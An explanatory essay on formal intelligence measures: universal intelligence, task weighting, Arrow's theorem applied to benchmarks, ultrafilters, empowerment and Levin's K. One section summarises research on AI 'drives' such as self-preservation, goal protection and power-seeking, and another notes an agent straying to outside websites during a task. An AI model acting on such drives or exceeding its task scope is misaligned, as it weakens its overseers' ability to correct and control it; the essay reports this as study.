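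They also proved that any agent a computer could run can score as close as we like to the maximum on some reference machine. For an agent that always does nothing, the machine needs to give a lot of weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so dominance can't replace weights as a way to rank agents. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice with 1 forever and anything else with 0 forever. AIXI therefore doesn't dominate even the agent that does nothing, and which of them ranks higher depends on the weights.

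### Why equal weights do not help

Giving every environment in a finite set the same weight avoids favouring some over others, but Hibbard proved that, under certain conditions, every agent then gets the same score. This result is a version of the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that all methods of searching for good solutions perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems.

For example, an agent can go left or right once, and each direction gives a reward of 0 or 1. There are four possible environments: neither direction gives 1, only left does, only right does, or both do. Going left gets a reward of 1 in two of them, and so does going right, so every agent averages 0.5 across the four.

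The agent can't use what it learned in the first round to do better in the second. Suppose it went left and earned 1. For every environment in which going left is rewarded again, there is another with equal weight that is identical up to this point but now gives no reward for going left. Hibbard's proof requires that the environment never return to exactly the same state, because otherwise an agent could learn what works there and use it again. He argues that this condition is reasonable because our universe never repeats itself exactly either.

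Learning from experience works in our universe because similar situations tend to have similar results. Weighting all environments equally removes this advantage, because environments that break a pattern then count as much as those that follow it. A measure that ranks learners above agents that act at random therefore has to give some environments more weight than others, and someone has to choose which ones.

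### Restricting the reference machine

One reply is to limit how complex the reference machine itself can be. Legg and Hutter suggested this limit, which should exclude machines with a special command for mazes. They expected that switching from one simple reference machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents that can deal with many environments.

This seems plausible when one agent is better than another almost everywhere, as the simple learner is better than the random agent. It seems less plausible for a bee and a person, who have different strengths, as the generalist and the specialist do.

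It is also hard to say which machines are reasonable. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another. He looked for a stable set of probabilities over all machines, but none exists. Another option is to accept only machines that need short interpreters to and from a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard.

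Requiring short interpreters may not exclude the bad machines. Leike and Hutter built a bad machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed routine unless AIXI expects almost no reward from doing so. If "almost no reward" means less than a thousandth of the maximum, this machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The interpreter that lets the standard machine run this machine's programs can also be short if the routine is simple.

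Hibbard's more practical proposal is to describe environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, and to set a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few tiny programs from dominating the score. Arithmetic makes it easy to write environments in which similar actions have similar results, as they often do in the physical world. More recently, *Artificiality's First Exam* proposed using a language model as the reference machine for a test of pattern-finding, with the model's settings fixed so that the same input always gives the same output.

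Alexander and Hutter, in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), suggest instead that this dependence on the choice of machine may reflect the existence of many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence could deliberately choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. This is a sensible use of the formula, but it gives a separate ranking for each kind of intelligence.

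### Weighting environments by how likely they are

To favour environments like those in our world, we could weight them by how often they occur there. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "pragmatic general intelligence" allows this. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he sought a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which combine some generality with some specialisation.

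Goertzel also separates goals from environments. His later work *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) sets out the calculation. The agent receives a goal as one of its inputs, and the goal determines the reward. Each environment has a probability, and each goal has a weight that depends on the environment, so finding nectar can matter a lot in a meadow and very little in an office. The score adds up the agent's expected success at each goal in each environment, multiplied by the environment's probability and the goal's weight. It counts success only over lengths of time that make sense for the goal.

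In the earlier example, suppose levers are four times as common as mazes, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The generalist scores 0.58 and the specialist 0.28. If mazes are four times as common, the specialist wins by 0.82 to 0.52. The order can still reverse, but the weights now describe something a researcher could study, such as how often an animal meets each task in a typical week.

Bees and people spend their time very differently, even when they live in the same garden, so weights based on one species' life would favour that species. Averaging the two sets of weights would require deciding how much each species' life should count. Goertzel's measure is therefore most useful when the question specifies a setting, for example, when asking which of two AI agents would do better at the work of a particular hospital.

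Goertzel offers two additions. The first divides an agent's success by the computing resources it used, so if two agents are equally successful, the one that used fewer resources scores higher. Legg and Hutter oppose making this part of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Goertzel's second addition measures breadth, or how evenly an agent's success is spread across goals and environments. An agent that is equally poor at everything can have great breadth, so breadth has to be used alongside a measure of success.

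### Agents that want something else

Universal intelligence gives a low score to an agent that pursues something other than the tester's reward, however well the agent pursues it. This is the most important objection to using the measure to compare species, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights.

An agent that wants to collect blue tiles might be tested in a maze where the reward is at the exit. It could work out how the doors open, remember every corridor and find all the tiles, but it would earn the reward only if it happened to pass through the exit. If it also pursued tiles instead of rewards in every other environment, its score would be almost useless as a measure of its skill.

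Alexander and Hutter proved an exact version of this. They allow punishments as well as rewards, so an agent can earn anything from −1 to 1 in an environment. They then use a reference machine that gives every environment the same complexity as its twin, which has rewards and punishments swapped. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so it loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Because the two environments have equal weight, the gains and losses cancel. The tile collector's universal intelligence is therefore exactly 0, the same as that of an agent that acts at random or does nothing.

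An agent that seeks punishment scores even lower. If a highly intelligent agent is changed to treat punishments as rewards, it uses all its ingenuity to be punished, and its score becomes the negative of the original agent's score. Alexander and Hutter accept this result because they take the measure to be about obtaining reward. But as Leike and Hutter note, scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, so an extremely low score is evidence of great ability. Alexander and Hutter also consider ignoring the minus sign, which would put the punishment seeker level with the original agent but leave the tile collector at 0.

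Legg and Hutter knew that putting the reward in the environment was a simplification. The universe doesn't contain rewards for particular agents, and a person who touches something hot feels the pain internally. They thought a more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" to interpret events in the environment and reward the agent accordingly. But they did not want the agent to control its own reward, because the perfect agent could then award itself the maximum all the time. For their purposes, it was enough to treat the goal system as part of the environment.

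Judging all agents by the same goals works for a program built to maximise a reward signal, because its motivation is fixed and differences in score reflect differences in ability. With a raven, the tester controls the food but not how much the raven wants it. Goertzel's version has the same difficulty, since an agent can receive a goal without adopting it. A raven that scores no better than a random agent may be unable to solve the tasks, or it may have spent the session looking for a place to hide its food.

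## Combining many scores into one order

Suppose for now that every agent tries hard at every task, so that its scores reflect what it can do. Ranking the agents may still be difficult, because each has several scores that must somehow be combined.

### Three agents and three tasks

Agents A, B and C each attempt a maze, a memory test and a mechanical puzzle. The last two columns show two possible totals, one with equal weights and the other with weights of 0.6 for the maze and 0.2 each for the memory test and the puzzle.

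| Agent | Maze | Memory | Puzzle | Equal weights | Maze weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

A beats C at everything. B beats C at the maze and the memory test and ties with it on the puzzle. Both therefore dominate C, so no positive weights could put C above either. But neither A nor B dominates the other. B leads with equal weights, and A leads when the maze counts for more.

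The partial order places both A and B above C, whatever the weights, but does not rank A against B. A single combined score ranks A against B and gives every gap a size, but that ranking and those sizes depend on the weights. For example, B's lead over C shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22 when the maze counts for more, although no choice of weights can reverse it.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. Suppose the tester replaces the maze with two similar mazes, and each agent gets its old maze score on both. With equal weights on all four tests, A now leads B by 0.65 to 0.60, although nobody has learned anything new about either agent. The ranking also depends on how the tester combines the scores. Ranking agents by their weakest result puts B first, while counting how many tasks each agent wins puts A first.

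Dominance becomes rarer as testers add tasks. If A scores 0.50 on a fourth task and C scores 0.55, A no longer dominates C. But A still has the higher total as long as the fourth task has less than two thirds of the weight. People who disagree about the exact weights might all accept that limit and so agree that A ranks above C.

### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any way of listing or weighting all the tasks that matter is arbitrary. To build a scale of general intelligence, someone would have to sort cognitive tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, and score every agent on each type. They would then have to combine the scores, perhaps with a formula that gives a low total to any agent that fails badly at something important. One such model could give an agent an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give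 it a very different number.

The first difficulty is deciding which abilities to include. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and vision is a large part of human cognition. But it's unclear whether vision belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles, or how much weight each should get. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see the same difficulty in weighing accumulated knowledge against flexible reasoning, which psychologists call crystallised and fluid intelligence.

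A list based on what people do well would favour people. We can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare us to a language model on a server in the desert with no power. Blaming the model for failing there might be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for doing badly in its environment.

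Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make. A program that labels pictures, for example, might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. This error seems to put the program far below a child on a single scale, but in a partial order it shows only that the program does not dominate the child. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally cautious about impressive results. A high score on an IQ test may go with wider abilities in people, but this doesn't show that it does so in a machine.

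Their argument still allows many comparisons. They accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. If almost every reasonable list and weighting gives the same order, that order is not arbitrary, even if the exact numbers are. The argument is strongest for pairs like A and B, whose order depends on the weights, and for claims about how much more intelligent one agent is than another.

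### When weights matter less

Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves make the loss of information depend on how weakly abilities correlate. Suppose two testers examine the same large group of agents. One gives the maze a weight of 0.6 and the other tasks 0.2 each, while the other gives the memory test 0.6 and the rest 0.2 each. If scores vary equally widely on every task, we can calculate how closely the testers' totals will agree:

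| Correlation between each pair of tasks | Correlation between the testers' totals |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.64 |
| −0.4 | −0.04 |

When the tasks correlate at 0.8, the testers will rank most agents similarly despite their disagreement. The best single number captures 87 per cent of the variation in the three scores, compared with a third when the tasks are uncorrelated. If agents that are good at one task tend to be bad at the others, as in the last row, the two totals are almost uncorrelated. Adding more tasks helps when they all correlate positively, because most ways of weighting a long list of such tasks give nearly the same order.

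But a correlation describes a group, and A and B could be exceptions. It also depends on who is in the group, so scores that rise together among people may not do so in a group of bees, people and AI systems. Psychologists use the term "general factor" for a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores. Only testing can show whether one exists across a given set of agents.

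A purpose can also determine the weights, as a particular setting does in Goertzel's measure. Suppose a rescue service is choosing between a dog with A's scores and a robot with B's scores to search damaged buildings. If finding routes makes up 60 per cent of the work, and memory and mechanical problems make up 20 per cent each, the service should prefer the dog.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this, because they treat general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. But the ranking then applies only to searching buildings. An employer who needs a good memory could choose B without disagreeing with the rescue service. Someone who just asks whether the dog or the robot is more intelligent has no particular job to base the weights on.

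### Letting each task vote

Another approach ignores the sizes of the scores and treats each task as a vote. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares AI benchmarks to elections in which models are the candidates and tasks are the voters. In the example, A beats B by two votes to one. This avoids having to decide how much a lead in the maze is worth on the memory test.

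But voting can produce a cycle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked at results for 23 older language models on 57 subjects. They used measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. Here is how three models ranked on questions about formal logic:

| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
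| Short answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two measures out of three, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Whichever model we put first, another beats it on two of the three measures. Gordienko and colleagues searched through different sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every other model. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude overall even though neither model had changed. The researchers found reversals like this in 44 subjects.

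The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, we might want a rule to meet these conditions:

- It always produces a ranking without cycles, however the voters rank the alternatives.
- It puts X above Y whenever every voter does.
- Its order for X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two.
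- No voter is a "dictator", whose preference for one alternative over another always prevails.

With three or more alternatives and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, and averaging ranks fails the third. Suppose a tester ranks three or more agents using only their order on each of a finite list of tasks. If the method must meet the first three conditions, a single task decides the whole ranking.

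It is debatable whether the theorem applies to tests. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Susan Hurley's objection that a moral value can rank a given set of candidates in only one way, whereas a voter could have ranked them differently. Three particular agents also seem to have only one possible ranking on a given maze, so a rule for those agents would not need to handle every possible combination of rankings. But testers usually want a rule that also works for agents they haven't tested yet, whose results could form many different patterns.

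Majority voting often produces a consistent ranking from real results. Gordienko and colleagues found that it always did so with three measures of accuracy, and 81 per cent of the time with one measure of accuracy plus speed and length. Zhang and Hardt found a similar pattern across 18 benchmarks, where irrelevant changes affected the overall ranking more when the models' rankings differed more from task to task. This is a problem for measuring general intelligence, because a test of it needs varied tasks.

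When voting gives no full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues first check whether one model beats all the others. If none does, they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. Users can then choose from it according to their priorities. The researchers tried the procedure on 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML. Forty gave a full ranking, 21 gave only a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

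Weighted averages avoid Arrow's result because they use the sizes of scores. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sizes help only if we can compare them between voters. A weighted average of test scores assumes we know how much an extra 0.1 in the maze is worth on the memory test. The rescaled scores for the thermostat and the doctor needed the same kind of assumption.

### Infinitely many voters

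Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, keeps the voting but uses infinitely many environments as voters. Each one votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it, or for a tie. A lead of 10,000 counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large.

A single environment would be a poor test of intelligence. Alexander shows that, when agents and environments involve no chance, an imitator can do as well as any given agent in any one environment while ignoring everything it observes. It repeats the agent's moves from a fixed list.

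A voting rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions if there are infinitely many voters. In *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, Eastaugh (2023) credits this result to Peter Fishburn in 1970, although Julian Blau apparently knew it ten years earlier. In *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, Kirman and Sondermann (1972) explained it by studying which groups of voters can decide an election.

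Those groups form an ultrafilter, which here is a collection of sets of environments that we treat as "majorities", even if they are not majorities in the ordinary sense. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce ultrafilters through four requirements:

- The empty set is not a majority.
- A majority remains one if it gains members.
- If a set is not a majority, the environments outside it are.
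- The environments that two majorities share also form a majority.

The last requirement is strange, because two majorities of a committee may share only one member, but it prevents cycles. Suppose A beats B in one majority of environments, and B beats C in another. The environments in both majorities are the only ones where A must beat C, so they must be enough to put A above C. In the language model example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and short answers, and Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed. Accuracy was the only measure in both pairs, and it was not enough to put GPT-4 above GPT-3.5.

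The requirements also explain why a finite number of voters leads to a dictator. If any majority is split in two, one of the parts must also be a majority. (If the first part isn't, everything outside it is, and so is the overlap between that and the original majority, which is the second part.) Repeatedly splitting whichever part is a majority can shrink a majority of eight environments to four, then two, then one, and that last environment decides every comparison. With infinitely many environments, the splitting can continue forever without reaching a single one. An ultrafilter is called "free" if no single environment is a majority by itself, and mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist.

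Alexander defines an electorate as a free ultrafilter together with an infinite list of environments. An electorate gives a ranking in which any two agents are either ordered or tied. The ranking never contains a cycle, and adding an agent never changes the order of the others. This construction made it possible to prove general results, including some about agents that stop once they have earned enough reward.

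One of these results is that a team acting like A in some environments and like B in the rest always ties with A or with B. The environments in which it acts like one of them must form a majority, so it ties with that one even if it combines their strengths and beats each of them in infinitely many environments.

### Why the method cannot rank real agents

Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments counts as a majority. If one did, splitting it repeatedly would leave a single environment that decides every comparison, a dictator, which a free ultrafilter rules out. Any real test covers finitely many environments, so one agent could beat another in a million of them and still rank lower, because the ranking depends on the infinitely many environments that nobody tested.

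A tester would also have to specify the ultrafilter. Suppose A wins in every odd-numbered environment on the list and B wins in every even-numbered one. The ultrafilter must treat either the odd or the even environments as a majority, and the agents' results give no reason to prefer either. Alexander also notes that although free ultrafilters exist, logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one.

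In *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability* (1997), Mihara proved a related result about voting rules for an infinite list of voters. If a rule respects unanimous preferences and considers each pair of alternatives separately, and an algorithm can compute its decision on every pair, the rule has a dictator. Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* (1997) gives a concrete example of a rule without a dictator, but calculating its decisions requires an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no algorithm can. Alexander accepts that the method is purely theoretical.

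Even in theory, a small share of the environments can decide the whole ranking. Under a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions, if we divide the environments into two halves, one half decides the ranking, and so does one half of that half, and so on. Kirman and Sondermann showed that when no single environment makes up a noticeable share of the total, there is no minimum size for a group that decides the ranking under such a rule.

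Alexander concludes that different electorates may rank the same agents differently, and considers this an advantage of the method because different electorates might measure different types of intelligence. Alexander and Hutter later made a similar suggestion about reference machines.

Choosing an ultrafilter also means making choices that other measures build into their formulas, such as how much to value early rewards over late ones. Alexander's method therefore removes the numerical weights but still requires a decision about which environments matter, the starting point of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection.

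### Intelligence and moral standing

People sometimes treat intelligence as a reason to give a being moral standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think strange intelligence complicates this in a way that depends on why intelligence is supposed to matter.

If intelligence or reasoning matters in itself, an AI system could deserve moral concern even if its abilities look nothing like ours. It might fail at things any child can do and still be highly intelligent in its own way. If we judged it by how closely it resembles people, we could overlook it.

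But intelligence may matter only because it tends to accompany something else, such as sentience (the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure) or membership of a moral community. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that this connection might not hold in strange intelligences. If it doesn't, an AI system that feels nothing could outperform a dog, which can suffer, on every task we set.

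## Measures meant to hold whatever an agent wants

The tile collector scored zero on universal intelligence because it wanted tiles rather than the tester's reward. Scoring it on tiles would be fairer, but someone would first have to discover that it wanted them. Some researchers have tried to avoid both problems by measuring things that would help an agent whatever it wanted. Others accept that each agent has its own goal and measure how much better than chance its search for that goal is.

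### Collecting what almost any goal requires

If one AI agent wanted to make as many paperclips as possible and another wanted to make staples, it would be silly to call the first unintelligent for making few staples. For a long time, the two would behave alike. Both would need metal, energy and knowledge of how machines work, and if capable enough, both might learn to draw energy from stars. They would differ mainly at the end, when one turned its metal into paperclips and the other into staples.

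One proposal is to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are things that help with almost any final goal. The measure covers results across many environments, so one piece of bad luck does not count against a good strategy. Two agents with the same score may still behave differently, for example by making paperclips or staples, and that difference is a clue to what each wants. An observer could therefore measure intelligence first and work out the goals afterwards.

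The idea draws on *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. According to Omohundro, such systems would try to improve themselves, keep their goals from changing, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

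Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for simplified environments. They studied agents that always take the best action for their goal, and asked which actions are best for most goals. In the video game Pac-Man, if a ghost kills the player, the game stays on its final screen forever. An agent could want that screen most, but it could also want any of thousands of other situations that it can reach only by staying alive. So for most long-run goals, the best action is to avoid the ghosts.

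This makes it plausible that skilled agents with different goals would secure some of the same things, but the agent that secures the most isn't necessarily the most intelligent. An oak tree collects far more energy in a summer than a raven does. A bear can use strength to take food that a raven has to get by cleverness, and an heir may have more money than someone who earned a fortune through skill. Counting only what agents gain from equal starting points would remove the advantage of inheritance, but a bear and a raven can't start with the same body. The measure works better for two AI models with the same tools and budget.

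Someone also has to decide how much knowledge is worth a given amount of energy, which is the same problem as weighting the maze against the memory test.

Some agents have little use for power. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a page from an online community that discusses AI, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such an agent might be very ingenious at living on almost nothing, but it would score near the bottom on a measure of power. An impatient agent would also tend to score badly, because it has less reason to gather resources for later.

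Suppose an agent that is otherwise good at gathering resources stops every hour to dig a ditch and fill it in again. The digging uses energy, so the agent's score falls. The lower score seems right if the digging is a fault in the agent's programming, but wrong if digging ditches is what it wants to do. Judging whether the score is right therefore requires knowing what the agent wants, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

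### Counting the outcomes an agent can bring about

Another approach counts an agent's options. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argued that the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group and the money in a person's bank account all give the organism more possibilities. Players of the board game Othello use a similar idea when they try to keep many moves available.

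Counting actions would not be enough, because several actions may have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed a concept from communications engineering. The capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line, is the greatest amount of information that the received signal can carry about the signal sent. They treated an agent's actions as the signal sent, and what the agent senses some steps later as the signal received:

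empowerment = the largest possible value of I(actions; later sensor state)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The agent would get the largest value by choosing its actions so that its later sensations revealed as much as possible about them. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

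When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). A robot that can go down any of four corridors has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the corridors look identical to its camera, it has three distinguishable outcomes and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a locked cupboard where every action leaves it in the same state, it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

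Empowerment is lower when an action's outcome depends partly on chance. Two buttons that reliably turn on two different lights give 1 bit, but if the wrong light comes on one time in ten, they give only about 0.53 bits. Effects that the agent can't perceive add nothing. For example, a person can make a particular neuron in their brain fire, but this gives them no empowerment unless they can sense the result.

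An agent's control over what it perceives may still be useless to it. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. The flash raises the animal's empowerment whether or not it helps the animal do anything else.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give a more extreme case, in which a person has one of four goals and three moves to reach it. An AI assistant can set up the controls in either of two ways:

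- The person can flip any one of seven switches at each move, or none. With eight options at each move, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. But no switch helps with any of the goals.
- The switches do nothing, but the person can reach whichever goal they choose. They can reach one of four goals on the first, second or third move, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

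Empowerment is much higher with the useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it with Heitzig and Potham's measure, which takes a list of goals and calculates how likely the person would be to reach each one if they tried. In this example, every goal has a probability of 0 with the switches and 1 without them. This is clearly the better result, but someone has to supply the list.

### Averaging over a great many goals

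Turner and colleagues also start from goals. They define an agent's power as the best reward it could get from its current position, averaged over a huge range of possible goals. They leave out any reward for the current position itself, because the agent can't affect it.

Suppose an agent has to choose a room and stay there forever. Each possible goal gives every room a random reward between 0 and 1. With one room, the agent gets 1/2 on average. With two, it can take the better one and get 2/3 on average.

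| Rooms to choose from | Empowerment (bits) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |

The two measures give the same ranking here, but their rankings can differ when an agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose it picks one room for the morning and another for the evening. In one building the morning room determines the evening room, while in another the agent can choose them separately. If both buildings offer the same evening rooms, and empowerment counts only where the agent can be in the evening, the buildings have equal empowerment. Power is higher in the second building, where the agent can choose the room it prefers at both times. Turner and colleagues accept that counting whole histories in empowerment might fix this.

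Power still depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to sit in a particular dead end, the dead end has the most power. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a place with more options has at least as much power for most ways of distributing rewards. The result allows exceptions, and the animals and AI systems we want to compare don't have goals drawn at random.

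Even when goals are random, the move that leads to more power can be the wrong one for most of them. In one example, a move leads to a position with a power of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the alternative, but it is the best move for only a third of the goals. Power is an average over goals, so a position's power can be high because the position is much better for a minority of them.

We can learn little about an agent's mind from its empowerment or power. Salge and colleagues calculate empowerment as if the agent could choose any actions, regardless of what it would actually do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of a body in its surroundings rather than a score for whatever controls the body. Power is calculated as if the agent made the best possible choices. A chess champion and a beginner therefore have the same empowerment and power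 when they play from the same position, and tying up the champion would reduce both measures.

Replacing the best achievable reward with the reward the agent actually gets would distinguish the champion from the beginner. But it would also turn the measure into a common-goal score much like Goertzel's, which requires the goals to be weighted and the agents to be willing to adopt them.

### Using what the agent actually does

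Empowerment can also take account of an agent's real behaviour. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use "effective empowerment", which measures how much an agent's action reveals about its later situation, beyond what its present situation already reveals. They average this over the situations the agent gets into. They hoped it would indicate general capability without anyone having to design tasks and mark the results.

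In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, agents had an effective empowerment of 0.29 bits when the prompt told them to reason before acting and 0.09 bits when it didn't. Across different models and prompts, agents with higher effective empowerment generally earned more reward. Song and colleagues also tested four models, all now well behind the best, on realistic websites. In three of the four types of site, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94.

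High effective empowerment did not always go with success at the task. On the fourth type of site, an online shop, effective empowerment was already fairly high and had no clear relationship with reward, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. The model Qwen did badly on tasks set in a copy of Reddit but had quite high effective empowerment. In 40 per cent of its attempts it went to outside websites, where it had real control over things that didn't matter to the task. In a test of customer service for a retailer, where every model failed more than 90 per cent of the tasks, the smaller models had higher effective empowerment than the larger ones. They made up invalid commands, which produced a wide variety of error messages.

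Another problem is that an agent has zero effective empowerment if it always does the same thing in the same situation, because anyone who knows the situation already knows the action. A honeybee that always took the best route from wherever it was would score zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that getting the most information through this kind of channel takes randomness, while pursuing a goal well tends to remove it.

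Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, so the same agent had reason to act differently in the same situation. Their formula doesn't include those goals, but its results depend on the agents having had them, and researchers can't give a honeybee a new goal by changing a prompt.

### Comparing an agent's search with chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, allow each agent its own goal and ask how much better than chance it is at reaching it. Their measure, K, is:

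K = log₁₀(cost of a random search / cost of the agent's search)

The two searches can be compared by time, energy or anything else they both use up. An agent that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each extra point means a search ten times as efficient. For example, a lock with three dials has 1,000 combinations, so random guessing takes about 1,000 tries. Someone who can feel a click when a dial is right might need ten, which gives them a K of log₁₀(1,000/10) = 2.

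This seems to help with the thermostat and the doctor, because difficult goals take longer to reach by chance, so an agent scores higher for reaching them. The measure does not directly include the size of the goal, which Levin treats separately as the "cognitive light cone".

To calculate K, an observer first has to describe a "problem space", which includes the states the agent could be in, the possible moves between them, the resources each move uses, the moves that are impossible, and the states that count as success. The random searcher has to search the same space.

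Chis-Ciure and Levin begin with the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which finds food by following a chemical signal. The food is 100 micrometres away, about ten times the length of the cell. They estimate how long a randomly wandering cell would take by squaring the distance and dividing by the rate at which such cells spread out, measured in tracking experiments at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. This gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell that follows the signal takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient, with a K of about 2.2 or 2.3. Another common formula for random wandering halves the advantage to 75 to 100 times, which lowers K by only 0.3.

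Their other example is a flatworm that regrows its head. In water containing barium chloride, most of the worms they describe lost their heads within three days. By day 37, the worms had grown new heads that tolerated the chemical. About 2,700 of the worm's genes were either more active or less active in the new heads than before.

Chis-Ciure and Levin estimated how long a random search would take, since nobody has observed a flatworm trying genes at random. They assumed that tolerance needs a coordinated change in just ten of the 2,700 genes, which can be chosen in about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways. They also assumed that 100,000 stem cells search at once, each trying a new set of ten every 30 hours. Trying every set would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm needed 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21. On this estimate, the worm was more than 10²¹ times as efficient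 as a random search.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call these assumptions conservative, since tolerance may involve many more than ten genes. But the number of genes has an enormous effect on the result. Keeping everything else in their calculation the same gives:

| Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 43.7 |

The worm does the same thing in each row. The calculation also assumes that only one set of genes works and that getting some of them right doesn't help. If a million different sets worked, random search would find one about a million times sooner, and K would fall by 6.

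Adding dials to the lock raises the score, just as moving the thermostat to a colder town did. With six dials there are a million combinations, but someone who can feel the clicks needs only about 20 tries. Their K rises from 2 to 4.7, although they are using the same trick. A very simple method can therefore get a very high score when the search space is vast.

Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as the model of random search. In their example of a small brain circuit, a random search could run through connection strengths, neurons' firing rates or entire firing sequences, and the choice changes the number of possible states by orders of magnitude. They see it as an advantage that researchers must state such choices openly to use K. Hochberg (2025) is similarly open in *Towards a Theory of Intelligences*, which proposes measuring intelligence relative to a goal's difficulty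 and defines difficulty by "an arbitrary standard", such as one individual's ability or a benchmark.

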